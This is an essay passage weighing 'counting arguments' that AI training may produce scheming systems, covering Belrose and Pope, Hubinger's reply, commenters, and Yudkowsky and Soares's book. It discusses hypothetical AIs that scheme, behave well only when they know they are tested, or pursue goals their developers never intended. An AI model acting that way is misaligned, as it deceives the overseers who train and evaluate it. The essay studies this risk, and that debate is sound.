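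Networks that fit their training examples but fail on new ones exist, and they are often close to networks that do well on both. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were near-perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. It gives the right answer for the six faces of a die because people make dice to be fair. If it is applied instead to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often stop on a corner. They also argue that an AI's goal is only a summary of its behaviour, so training does not give the AI a separate goal that could be random. They put the probability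 that scheming will emerge by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, answered that they should have counted a network's possible settings rather than its possible sets of answers, because training adjusts the settings, and many settings can give the same answers. Suppose a network has 100 bits of settings. If a rule for addition takes up 30 of them, the other 70 can have any value, so 2^70 networks contain the rule. If a particular table of memorised sums takes up 90 bits, only 2^10 networks contain it. Networks with the rule therefore outnumber those with the table by 2^60 to one, so counting networks correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

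This answer defends counting by turning it into an argument about simplicity, because simpler rules leave more bits free. Steven Byrnes, who commented on the essay, calls the two arguments "two sides of the same coin". Another commenter, Zack Davis, asked what the counting then contributes. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly every possible guess about its chance of landing heads is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance is close to 60%.

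Davis seems right that the weights someone gives the possibilities determine the conclusion, and nobody knows the right weights for large networks. Hubinger conceded that people don't understand the possible settings of neural networks well enough to count over them effectively.

Davis also cited an experiment with a game-playing program. Researchers trained it on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Putting the coin in random places in about 2% of the training episodes fixed this. Astronomically many bizarre rules would have fitted both kinds of level, but the program didn't learn any of them.

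The fix worked because the two rules gave different results once the coin moved. Byrnes pointed out that a schemer would get the right answers whatever the developers put in its training, because doing so is the best way to pursue almost any long-term goal. Experiments in which networks learn to add or to find coins are therefore good evidence against the strict counting argument, but much weaker evidence about an AI that knows when it is being tested. Byrnes agreed that the game program was far from capable of scheming.

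In 2026, commenters on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* applied the counting argument to the measures themselves. One conceded that many measures are possible, but argued that almost all of them give friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds in very specific information. The essay's author replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. The author suggested that, of all the possible genomes that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, and most would produce something like a blob of brain. But evolution produced legs again and again. We don't know how hard it is to set up a training process that produces harmless AI as reliably. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author still thought that counting gives some evidence.

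### Yudkowsky and Soares's book

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) sums up the book's thesis, that building a superintelligence in the near future would almost certainly lead to human extinction. According to the book's online resources, an AI might not want what its developers trained it to want because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI that learned to paint a barn red might care about red barns, or about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. All these motives lead to a red barn, but a much smarter AI might act on them in very different ways.

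Unlike the trillion-bit argument, this is about what training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares support it with the case of human evolution. Natural selection "trained" people to reproduce, but nobody queues around the block to donate to a sperm bank. They also ran an informal online poll, which they advise readers not to take too seriously. It asked people whether they would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to be born with one of their chromosomes. About 49% said no. Since a child inherits 23 chromosomes from each parent, the offer was worth more than 43,000 children in genetic terms. (Yudkowsky and Soares give half that figure, because they divide by 46.)

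The evolutionary case is good evidence that a selection process can produce motives that differ from what it selects for. It is weaker evidence that AI training will do so, because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a model, change its examples and train it again. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on analogies and offer no testable theory. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares counting arguments about AI to creationists' claims that working proteins are too rare to arise by chance. The comparison is fair to the trillion-bit argument, since Maynard Smith answered Salisbury by showing that evolution doesn't search at random. It is less fair to the barn example, where the worry is that selection works but can't distinguish between the painters.

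Some writers have tried to say which goals training is likely to produce. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* argues that training keeps replacing parts of a network with others that are better at achieving goals. The old goals came from all the parts working together, so they are lost in the change, and a later agent can have different ones. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* is more cautious. It says that the vast majority of possible goals fall into an "other" category, but that it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would acquire most of them. The goals that developers intend would also earn high reward, so those are candidates too.

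### Which arguments need strange minds to be likely

Some arguments that use the idea of a space of minds require only that at least one strange mind be possible. Others require that strange minds be likely, which the size of the space can't show.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A mind need not feel human emotions | One possible mind without them |
| Intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness | One possible mind that is intelligent and unkind |
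| Almost any goal could go with high intelligence | Possible minds with a wide range of goals |
| Some unexplored ways of living are worth seeking | At least one valuable way of living that people could reach |
| Most intelligent aliens think very differently from us | Facts about how evolution usually goes |
| The next powerful AI will have alien goals | Facts about what its training tends to produce |

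Someone who argues for caution about switching on a powerful AI needs a reason to think that the way people build AI has a real chance of producing dangerous designs, even if that chance is well below half. Waiting until disaster is more likely than not would be reckless, since people refuse to board aircraft with a far smaller chance of crashing. But the mere possibility of disaster isn't enough, since all the air in a room could in principle drift into one corner, and nobody prepares for that.
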